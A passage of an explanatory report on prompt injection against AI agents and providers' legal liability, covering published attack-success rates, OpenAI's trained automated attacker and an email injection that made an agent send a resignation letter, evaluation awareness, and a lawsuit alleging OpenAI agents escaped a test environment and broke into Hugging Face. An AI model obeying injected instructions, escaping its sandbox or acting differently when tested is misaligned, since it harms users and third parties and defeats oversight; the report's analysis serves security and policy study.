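In November 2025 Anthropic extended the product to all subscribers of its Max plan. By then it was testing it with an adaptive attack program that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates are the share of individual attacks that worked, among those the model encountered. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means about 30 to 45 successes. Those could all have come from one or two weak environments or been spread across most of them, and the two cases would call for quite different repairs. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

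By August 2026, attacks in an older internal test no longer succeeded against newer models, so Anthropic retired the test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a harder replacement with attacks from professional red-teamers. On this test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025. Those safeguards had stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the earlier test, but only about one in twenty in the new one. The tests also differed in other ways, including the model's reasoning settings and the software that graded the results, so the exact ratio is not very informative. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the November result depended heavily on which attacks Anthropic already knew.

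The newest safeguards did much better on the harder test. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in scenarios that Anthropic considered low in severity. At the same time, Anthropic changed the product so that, by default, Claude takes actions without asking the user if a classifier judges them safe. Users can switch this off. So Anthropic used part of the security improvement to make the product more convenient. That may be a fair exchange, but users can't assume that their risk of harm fell as much as the attack success rate, because they now have fewer chances to stop a successful attack.

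OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it came with a mode for browsing without the user's login details, a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, and systems for detecting attack campaigns. Users soon posted injections that worked, including one that hid commands in a web page's buttons to copy text to the clipboard.

Two months later OpenAI described an automated attacker that it had built for Atlas. The attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded when an injection worked. While planning, it can send a draft injection to a simulator, which runs a copy of the browser agent against the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI expects its attacker to have an advantage over outsiders because they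 don't see the agent's full reasoning.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker sent the user an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the resignation letter instead. Other attacks led the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

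This is a stronger attacker than most companies could build, and it tests the long sequences of actions a browser agent can take. But OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the update helped. People could use Anthropic's numbers, despite their problems, to dispute its decision to launch.

### Injection scores in the 2026 system cards

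A system card is a document that a developer publishes to describe a new model and the developer's tests of it. In 2026, these cards were the main public source of prompt injection scores.

OpenAI now reports test results for both direct and indirect attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks, hidden in things like emails and web pages, succeeded 3.77% of the time, roughly 75 times as often. The indirect rates for two sibling models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives the figures OpenAI reported on 7 October for a newer model: 99.99% robustness to direct attacks and 97.13% to indirect ones. Indirect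 attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, about a quarter less often than for GPT-5.6 Sol if the tests were the same. The indirect figure is the relevant one for the inbox assistant, so an email company that advertised 99.99% would be misleading its customers.

Anthropic's cards give more detail. VentureBeat reported that the card for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks down results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A company that read only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the same model operate a desktop.

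The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that attackers with up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Zero successes in 129 scenarios don't justify the headline. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might do, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. They are not a random sample, because real attackers look for whatever the testers left out.

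VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, covered injection in four kinds of work and showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts on three of them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score for known attacks on connected services, and Meta offered a public benchmark of 97 tasks. VentureBeat found no injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google may well test for injection internally, but a company that builds on Gemini can't see the results.

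| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
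| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 3 | No published injection test | | | VentureBeat |

The fourth column doesn't give a fair ranking of the models because the rows measure different things. A rate within 15 attempts counts a scenario as lost if any of the 15 works, while an average per attempt is the share of all attempts that work. Some tests include the product's safeguards and others use only the model. The attackers also differ, and a developer that tests with a better attacker will publish a worse score. Scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable over time either. According to *Gray Swan*, a set of notes on the firm's work, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark when they tested Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model.

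Anthropic tells users of its Chrome extension that, with Opus 4.8, attacks succeed less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test that combines techniques known to work. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on the same model succeeded 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. If those attempts were independent, the rate would be nearly 0.4% per attempt, about five times the figure users see. Both numbers may be correct, since the extension has extra safeguards. But a user who sees only the lower one can hardly know that it comes from a test of known techniques.

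A model may also behave differently in a test. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It told readers to consider the results together with its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The warning concerns alignment, not injection, but a model that notices an obviously fake mailbox might be more suspicious of the emails in it, so testers should make the imaginary accounting firm as ordinary as they can.

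### Tests by outsiders

Developers choose the attacks in their own tests and decide which results to publish, so outside tests are valuable even if they are smaller. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an early outside test in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, the public benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time.

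The testers also repeated each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, success within 25 tries would have been practically certain. Evidently the testers could not achieve some of the attacker's goals however often they tried, much as with Opus 4.5. The model is long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current products. The method is still useful, because a few motivated people were enough to overturn a test result of 11% that had looked reassuring.

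In March 2026 Gray Swan released the results of a large public competition in which participants had to make an agent carry out a harmful instruction and keep the user from noticing. This is the right goal for testing the inbox assistant, since an employee who reads an accurate summary of the morning's mail has no reason to suspect that client files have left the firm. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

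Zou reports that attacks in an earlier Gray Swan competition had a 100% success rate against agents from ten leading laboratories, and that 4% of chats led to a rule violation. The first figure presumably means that somebody eventually broke each agent, while the second is the chance that a particular chat did. A provider would prefer to quote the 4%, but the 100% matters more to an attacker with time to spare.

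Gray Swan has commercial ties to the companies whose models it ranks. It sells them private tests, and employees of three of them co-wrote the competition paper. In December 2026 it launched a public tracker of model risks that includes a benchmark for indirect injection. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, keeps control over what it publishes and has a policy on conflicts of interest, and it lets others reuse the results. Open results are probably the most useful of these safeguards, since other researchers can check them. The chipmaker Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but not the injection benchmark.

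Outside tests can also fill gaps that developers leave. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May 2026, lists an attack success rate of 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest of five models, 27.2% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and 10.7% against Opus 4.6. These results describe the models alone, not the assistants that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell. An email company choosing between the models would still want to know that attacks succeeded almost three times as often against one as against another, and it had no score from Google to compare with Wizwand's.

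Most products have far less published evidence of testing than these examples. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent AI agents and also contacted their developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. The developers may still have run tests. Some may keep results private to avoid helping attackers, which is a fair reason to withhold a working injection but a weak one to withhold an attack success rate. Either way, business customers have very little information for comparing the agents' safety.

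### Staged release and its subjects

After testing, a provider can offer the feature to everyone at once or to a small group first. Anthropic used Claude for Chrome within the company, then gave it to 1,000 subscribers in an August 2025 pilot and to all Max plan subscribers in November. It announced general availability about a year after the pilot. OpenAI released Atlas to the public in October 2025, but offered its agent mode only as a preview for paying subscribers.

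The best reason for a staged release is that it limits the damage, since an attack on a feature with 1,000 users can compromise at most 1,000 mailboxes. Anthropic also notes that internal tests can't reproduce the range of sites people visit or the requests they make. A pilot fills that gap mostly for ordinary use, because a criminal has little reason to develop an attack for 1,000 people who have all received warnings. An uneventful pilot is therefore weak evidence that a product can withstand determined attackers. Pilots are much better at showing how often the safeguards block harmless pages or interrupt people for no reason.

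The pilot's users were also unusual. Anthropic looked for trusted testers without sensitive or safety-critical systems and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. An accounting firm would have been a poor candidate, so it could learn little about its own risks from the pilot's results.

Giving security researchers early access to Atlas could have produced many of the same reports as its full launch, without putting the general public's accounts at risk in the meantime. Supporters of a full launch can argue that it brings attacks to light faster. OpenAI says it looks for attacks across its worldwide user base, reproduces them and uses them to improve its defences, and outsiders found weaknesses in Atlas within weeks. A full launch is easier to justify for an assistant that only drafts text than for one that can act on a logged-in bank account.

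The objection to either kind of release is that the provider is using its customers as test subjects. Willison (2025) called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate a "catastrophic failure rate" and found it hard to imagine that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He acknowledged that the figure applied to a mode Anthropic did not recommend. Still, Anthropic released the product to paying customers knowing that about one in nine attacks in its tests had succeeded.

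Anthropic's best answer to the objection that it used customers as test subjects is that they volunteered, could read the figures before joining and could remove the extension at any time. The objection is stronger against a full launch without published results, which makes every user a test subject without telling them the risk. But it is hard to say how many volunteers understood the 11.2% figure, which was an attack's chance of success in a particular test, not a volunteer's chance of being harmed.

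The clients whose letters are in a volunteer's mailbox have not agreed to the test either. Providers can avoid some of this problem by using imaginary firms, paid testers and competitions in which the public attacks the product instead of depending on it. When they do need real mailboxes, they can add both users and abilities in stages. The inbox assistant could begin by summarising mail for a few volunteer firms, with no way to send anything out and no access to client folders. The provider would still learn how people use it and how the filter treats their genuine mail. It could then let the assistant draft replies for staff to send by hand, and consider letting it send them only after another round of attacks on that version.

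## Reasonable care: how negligence law would judge a provider

If the accounting firm's assistant emails a client's tax documents to a stranger and the client wants compensation, she will probably have to rely on negligence, unless a contract or statute gives her a claim. Negligence is the part of the common law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs outside contract) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

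A user who sues a provider for negligence has to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care, that it breached this duty by being less careful than a reasonable company in its position, that the breach caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. If she fails to prove any of these, she gets nothing, however careless the provider was.

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a provider must pay for a loss caused by prompt injection. The rulings on hidden text in Brazil and Connecticut punished the people who had planted it. In Ramakrishnan's list, most of the first tort suits over large AI models concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide or fed delusions. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five of these suits in January 2026, but settlements set no precedent. Lawyers therefore have to reason from much older cases, such as those about barges and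 auditors.

### Duty and purely economic loss

A company that can foresee a risk of injuring people or damaging their property generally has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid it. The duty is much narrower for "pure" economic loss, which is money lost without any injury or damaged property. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender lost money on a loan after relying on a careless audit report that accountants had prepared for their client. New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Judges worry that without a limit like this, one mistake could make a defendant liable to any number of strangers for any amount.

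Ramakrishnan illustrates how far the rule goes with a hypothetical famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts making intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets. People who lose money by following the parrot's tips can't sue the trader, even if he should have foreseen it. Ramakrishnan thinks courts applying current doctrine would also reject such claims against a company that carelessly releases a fraudulent AI agent, and he considers this a serious gap in the law.

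The client with the leaked tax documents may fall into the same gap. Her losses are probably economic, such as the cost of protecting herself against identity theft, and she has never dealt with the provider. She has a much better claim against the accounting firm, which accepted her documents and owed her confidentiality. The firm could then try to recover the money from the provider, but whether it succeeds will depend largely on their contract. If the injection had deleted files instead of leaking them, the firm might claim property damage, though courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property.

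English law has a similar rule, with an exception for defendants who have assumed responsibility towards the claimant. A provider that directly promised clients that it would protect their documents might fall within the exception, but ordinary advertising to accounting firms probably isn't enough.

A recent New York case may help claimants more. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), the court let outsiders sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded them, though a dissenting judge objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was especially likely to commit fraud. The provider of an inbox assistant likewise has every reason to expect the assistant to obey some forged instructions. But the bank's employee was the wrongdoer, while the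 assistant is more like an employee whom a fraudster has deceived, so a court could decline to extend the case.

### Breach: the Hand formula

If the provider owed a duty, a court must decide whether it was careful enough. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose from its moorings and sank while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*. Most precautions only reduce the probability, so their burden should be compared with the expected loss they avoid.

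Here is an example with invented figures. For $2 million a year, an email provider could stop its assistant from sending mail outside the firm once it has read outside mail. Without this block, there is a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs customers and their clients $100 million in total. The block lowers that chance to 1%, which reduces the expected annual loss from $5 million to $1 million. Launching without the block is negligent by this test, because spending $2 million would avoid $4 million of expected loss.

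The block also makes the assistant less useful, because employees have to send some messages by hand. If a million users each lose $2.50 worth of convenience a year, the total cost of the block rises to $4.5 million, more than the $4 million it avoids. Launching without the block is then reasonable, even though the danger to the client hasn't changed.

Lost usefulness matters, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules partly because it can take account of AI systems' benefits to other people. But the provider has an interest in a high estimate of the inconvenience, and it holds most of the evidence. The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of whose they are, although users get the convenience, the provider gets the revenue, and much of the loss falls on clients who have no say.

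The reversal also depends on comparing the block with doing nothing. Suppose the provider could instead have the assistant ask the user before it emails any new outside address:

| Measure (invented figures) | Provider's cost | Lost usefulness | Yearly chance of the $100m loss | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | 5% | $0 | $0 |
| Ask before emailing a new outside address | $0.5m | $0.5m | 2% | $3m | $2m |
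| Block outside email after reading outside mail | $2m | $2.5m | 1% | $4m | −$0.5m |

A provider that proves blocking would have been too burdensome can still be negligent for not asking the user first. Claimants usually have to name the precaution that the defendant should have taken, so their lawyers would do better to choose the less burdensome one.

The result is just as sensitive to the probabilities. The example's drop from 5% to 1% assumes that the measure stops four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Anthropic's safeguards of November 2025 did about that well in one of its tests, but stopped only about one in twenty in a later, harder test. If the block did no better than that, the yearly chance of a loss would fall only from 5% to 4.75%, and the provider would spend $2 million to avoid $250,000 of expected loss. Two honest experts relying on different tests could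 therefore disagree about whether the provider was negligent. But a rule in ordinary code, such as the block, should be much easier to assess than a filter.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and juries usually decide what a reasonable company would have done. The formula mainly helps identify which facts the two sides need to argue about.

### Custom, guidance and the Bolam test

Courts can also compare the provider with others in its industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Following custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive, and falling below it is usually strong evidence of carelessness.

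Coding tools may already have a custom of asking for permission. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Claude Code may require the user's approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests, and how OpenAI's Codex combines a sandbox with approval rules. An email provider whose assistant contacts strangers without asking would have to explain why email needs less care. Google would also find it awkward to defend its decision on invisible characters in emails, since three competing assistants resisted the same attack. A custom of testing before launch is harder to establish, because most developers of AI agents publish no results.

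Published guidance helps prove what a reasonable provider should have known and when, though it does not bind a court in a negligence case. In the English case of *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), invisible cracks in glass containers had contaminated an anaesthetic and left two patients paralysed. The hospital was not negligent because nobody knew of the danger when they were operated on in 1947. A provider might have used this defence against a claim over hidden text in an email in 2022, but hardly after Greshake and colleagues described such attacks in February 2023. In December 2025, the UK's NCSC also published advice to assume that prompt injection will sometimes work and to limit the damage. Given this advice, it is hard to excuse a provider that relied on the model alone to resist attacks, but the advice is too general to settle whether a provider should have found a particular leak.

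A provider's own publications may become evidence against it. OpenAI has advised developers to give an agent the same controls they would give a human in the same job. If OpenAI left such a control out of its own product, a claimant would quote that advice.

English courts judge skilled professionals by the more lenient Bolam test, which comes from a 1957 case about a patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. A professional is not negligent if a responsible body of people in the same profession would have accepted the practice, even if others would not. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court may reject the professionals' opinion if it has no logical basis.

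It is unclear whether a court would extend the *Bolam* test to a software company. Two US scholars whom Ramakrishnan cites, Chinmayi Sharma and Bryan Choi, have suggested a professional standard for AI developers modelled on medicine. If a court did apply *Bolam*, the provider would benefit from disagreement among security engineers, because it could probably find respectable experts who would accept an assistant that reads outside mail and asks before sending anything. An expert who approved of relying on a filter alone would have to justify that view despite published attacks that beat nearly every filter, and a court might reject that opinion under the *Bolitho* exception.

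Bolam also suits the provider's technical decisions better than its commercial ones. A court could defer to engineers on which of two ways to isolate untrusted text, but there seems little reason to defer to them on whether to launch before a competitor does. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using Bolam to decide what doctors must tell patients about risks. Patients are entitled to know about any risk that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. By analogy, a court might ask what an accounting firm would want to know about injection before switching on the assistant, rather than what other providers usually disclose.

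### Causation and the attacker's crime

The client must next show that she would probably have avoided the loss if the provider had taken the missing precaution. This requirement can defeat a claim even where the provider was plainly careless. Suppose she complains that the provider left out safeguards like those in Anthropic's browser pilot, which stopped about 53% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Because that is just over half, she could argue that they would probably have stopped the attack on her. If they had stopped only about 5%, as Anthropic's later safeguards did in the harder test, her claim would fail.

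Her case is therefore much stronger if she complains about a missing limit in ordinary code. If the software had blocked emails to strangers after reading outside mail, the tax documents could not have left by email. The provider might reply that the attacker would have used another route, as the ReLeak researchers did. That reply is weaker when the real attacker used the simplest route available, because it relies on a better attack than the one that happened.

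The provider usually holds the evidence on this point. Yao proposes that courts treat missing or selectively designed logs as evidence of defective design, and that they may draw an inference against whichever company controlled the logging. A firm trying to prove that someone tampered with Copilot's memory could use this argument, given the gap in Microsoft's audit log.

The provider's other obvious defence is that a criminal caused the harm. Courts have often held that a stranger's deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and the harm, but they usually make an exception where the crime is exactly what the precaution should have prevented. In the English case of *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out to buy wallpaper, and a thief stole the owner's jewellery. The decorator had to pay because the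 reason for locking a door is to keep thieves out. The American Law Institute's summary of US tort law, the Restatement (Second) of Torts, contains much the same exception.

An email provider similarly limits outgoing mail because attackers send malicious emails. The attacker's crime is therefore a fairly weak defence on causation. It is a better defence on duty, because courts are reluctant to make people protect strangers from criminals. Unlike the decorator, who had a contract with the householder, the provider has no contract with the client.

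Causation also requires the harm to be foreseeable. Yao thinks this requirement is hard to apply to AI because nobody can predict which steps an agent will take. Other scholars answer that it is enough to foresee the general type of failure. Injection is an easier case than most, since researchers have published the attacks in detail. After EchoLeak used a Microsoft service to relay stolen data in 2025, Microsoft could hardly argue that the same technique was unforeseeable when SearchLeak and ReLeak used it in 2026. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, also bars a provider from defending itself simply by saying that its model acted autonomously.

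### Damage and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Negligence requires actual damage, so nobody can sue in negligence for having used a vulnerable assistant that no one attacked. EchoLeak and SearchLeak have no known victims, so courts are unlikely to decide in an ordinary negligence claim whether Microsoft was careful enough. Even the client may struggle to recover damages if a stranger has her tax documents but hasn't yet used them, because courts usually compensate distress without physical injury only in narrow circumstances.

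She might instead sue under the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets some victims of unauthorised computer access sue for their losses. The attacker is the natural defendant, but she may never find him. She can't use the Act to sue the provider for careless software design, because its section on civil claims excludes those for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware.

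The exclusion covers only claims under that statute, so she can still sue for negligence under state law. The Act does not give software companies general immunity. In practice, she loses a federal route around the limits on economic loss.

Ramakrishnan gives an example of the resulting gap. An AI model malfunctions and repeatedly gets into a company's online database. It damages nothing, but the company has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. A human who did this might have violated the Act. Tort law currently gives the company no claim against a developer that carelessly released the model, and a court that wanted to help would have to create a new duty by borrowing the Act's content.

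### Proposals for a clearer standard

Yao's "Reasonable Agent Standard", from June 2026, would give courts a list of features to look for instead of leaving open what counts as reasonable care. Before any action that is irreversible, affects third parties or has significant financial or legal consequences, the agent should describe the action and get the user's confirmation. When people are likely to rely on its advice, it should show how certain it is and where its information comes from. During long tasks, it should check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal. The company that controls the records should keep a tamper-evident log of prompts, tool calls and approvals.

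The main advantage of this proposal is that a judge can check whether a confirmation step exists much more easily than whether a 1.4% attack success rate is acceptable. A confirmation step would also have caught the email of tax documents to a stranger, but it would do much less against silent leaks like ReLeak. Yao acknowledges that users may get used to confirming everything and that nobody has yet tested the standard against court decisions or users' actual behaviour.

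Users can choose to let an agent act without asking, and Yao would reduce the provider's responsibility if that choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. These conditions would be hard to meet for a product like Anthropic's Chrome extension. By default, Claude acts without asking if a classifier judges the action safe, so a user who never opened the settings has not made a specific choice.

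Yao also sorts harmful steps by how they relate to what the user asked for. If an agent picks its own unauthorised means to the user's goal, Yao compares it to an independent contractor and asks who failed to constrain it. If it abandons the user's goal, Yao compares it to an employee pursuing his own business and would hold the developer strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. None of Yao's four worked cases involves an injection, and the distinction works poorly for injection. An email that simply orders the assistant to send out tax documents makes it abandon the summary. An email that presents sending them as a necessary step in preparing the summary seems to make it choose an unauthorised means. The provider's conduct is the same in both cases, but whether the client has to prove fault would depend on the attacker's wording.

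Ramakrishnan would keep ordinary negligence but extend it in two ways. The first is a duty on AI developers to take care not to release agents whose behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did the same. This duty fits the fraudulent sales agent well, but not obviously the inbox assistant, since a human secretary who sent out the documents because a forged letter fooled her would have committed no crime. Ramakrishnan's alternative version would suit the client better. It covers behaviour that violates clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties, and most people would expect an assistant not to send their tax documents to strangers.

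His other change would let a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned take her case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness, and the jury could find for her on that basis. He argues that outsiders have trouble finding expert witnesses because many independent testers used to work for the large AI companies and depend on them for access to their models. But the change assumes that some accidents ordinarily happen only through carelessness, and a successful injection is not clearly one of them, since even a careful provider can't stop every attack. Perhaps the best compromise would be to let the jury infer carelessness from a leak through a known type of exit, but not merely because an injection worked.

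Other scholars would drop the fault requirement. Yao cites David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable rule for advanced AI, and others who favour compulsory insurance or compensation funds. The choice of rule matters for prompt injection because precautions never remove all the risk. In the invented example, a provider satisfies the Hand formula by having the assistant ask before emailing new addresses, but a 2% yearly chance of a $100 million loss remains. Under negligence law, the victims bear that expected loss of $2 million a year. Strict liability would move it to the provider, which could raise its prices or decide not to launch.

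Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability may discourage developers from releasing models that greatly benefit people who never pay for them. The objection is persuasive for a model that helps find security flaws in everybody's software, but less so for an inbox assistant, because most of the benefit goes to customers the provider can charge. Yao accepts that strict liability or compulsory insurance works better when evidence is truly unavailable or the company at fault cannot pay.

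### Skipping the red-team test

A claimant could also argue that launching an inbox assistant without attacking it first is evidence of breach. A provider that never tested its product has no estimate of how often attacks succeed, so it can't have weighed the risk against the cost of precautions. The testing methods are public, several competitors use them, and a basic test costs little compared with building the product. In several of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases, the developer's careless act is failing to test a model for some dangerous tendency.

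This argument is strong on breach but weaker on causation. The client would have to show that a reasonable test would have found the route the attacker used, and that the provider would then have closed it or delayed the launch. That seems plausible if the attack was a plain request in an email to forward documents, which any competent tester would try early. It would be harder to show if the attack combined several obscure bugs.

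Courts have a further reason to count a missing test against the provider. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because claimants can use the findings against them. A provider that tests its assistant, learns that one attack in nine succeeds, and launches it with a warning would have to explain that number in court. A competitor that launches a similar assistant without testing it could say it knew of no problem. Treating a missing test as evidence of breach would reduce this advantage.

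Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider going further than courts can, by allowing extra damages against a developer that harms someone without having hired independent evaluators. For catastrophic harms, he suggests they also consider extra damages against a developer that left out a precaution a comparable developer used. He doubts that even this would be enough, because a company facing ruin has little to lose by taking more risks. He concludes that regulators need powers to check developers' work before harm occurs.

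### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over inadequate safeguards in its testing. The case concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident did not involve prompt injection, because no attacker had given the agents hostile text.

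According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. Attorney General Bonta alleges it was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models while experimenting with them, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

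The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, partly over allegedly misleading statements about safety, and for public nuisance, a wrong that harms a whole community. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. The state also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks.

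OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state complains it got little real information from its subpoenas. No court has ruled on these claims.

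The suit contains no negligence claim, so the state does not have to prove a duty to a particular victim, which the accounting firm's client might fail to do. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI does include negligence, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), but it concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public and is not about injection either.

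Some of the arguments in the California case would still come up in a negligence case over injection. Pusateri's point about other laboratories is an appeal to custom, and *The T.J. Hooper* is the standard answer to it. The state argues in its nuisance claim that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is worded much like the Hand formula. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the July attack as a "warning shot", and that description makes it harder for any developer to call such escapes unforeseeable in future.

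The case also matters to providers that do red-team their products. An email company that tests its assistant with an automated attacker has to make sure the attacker can reach only the imaginary firm's mailboxes, because running a test that harms outsiders could itself be careless.

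## Security duties in legislation and product liability law

The accounting firm's client would struggle to win a negligence claim, mainly because her loss is economic and she has no contract with the provider. Legislation can avoid both obstacles. It can set security requirements that apply before anyone is hurt, let a regulator enforce them, or let a victim claim without proving carelessness. No single law does all of this for prompt injection, and the EU law that deals most directly with insecure software may not cover an assistant that runs only in the cloud.

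### The Cyber Resilience Act and cloud assistants

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that are sold in the EU and connect to a device or network, such as an email program on a laptop. It mainly binds manufacturers.

It is hard to decide whether the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers cloud services. The European Commission adopted guidance on this on 27 July 2026, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding effect. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act covers software only if users can download, install or otherwise receive it and operate it on their side. Software that runs remotely is usually outside the Act, so an assistant that people use only through a website would usually not be covered.

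Remote processing falls under the Act when it forms part of a product. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, lists three conditions: the processing happens at a distance, the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design. An inbox assistant inside an installed email program appears to meet all three. Its "summarise" button does not work without the provider's servers, and it doesn't matter that summarising is not the program's main function or that the provider rents the servers. A language model licensed from another company is probably not part of the product in this sense, but the provider still has to assess it like any other outside component.

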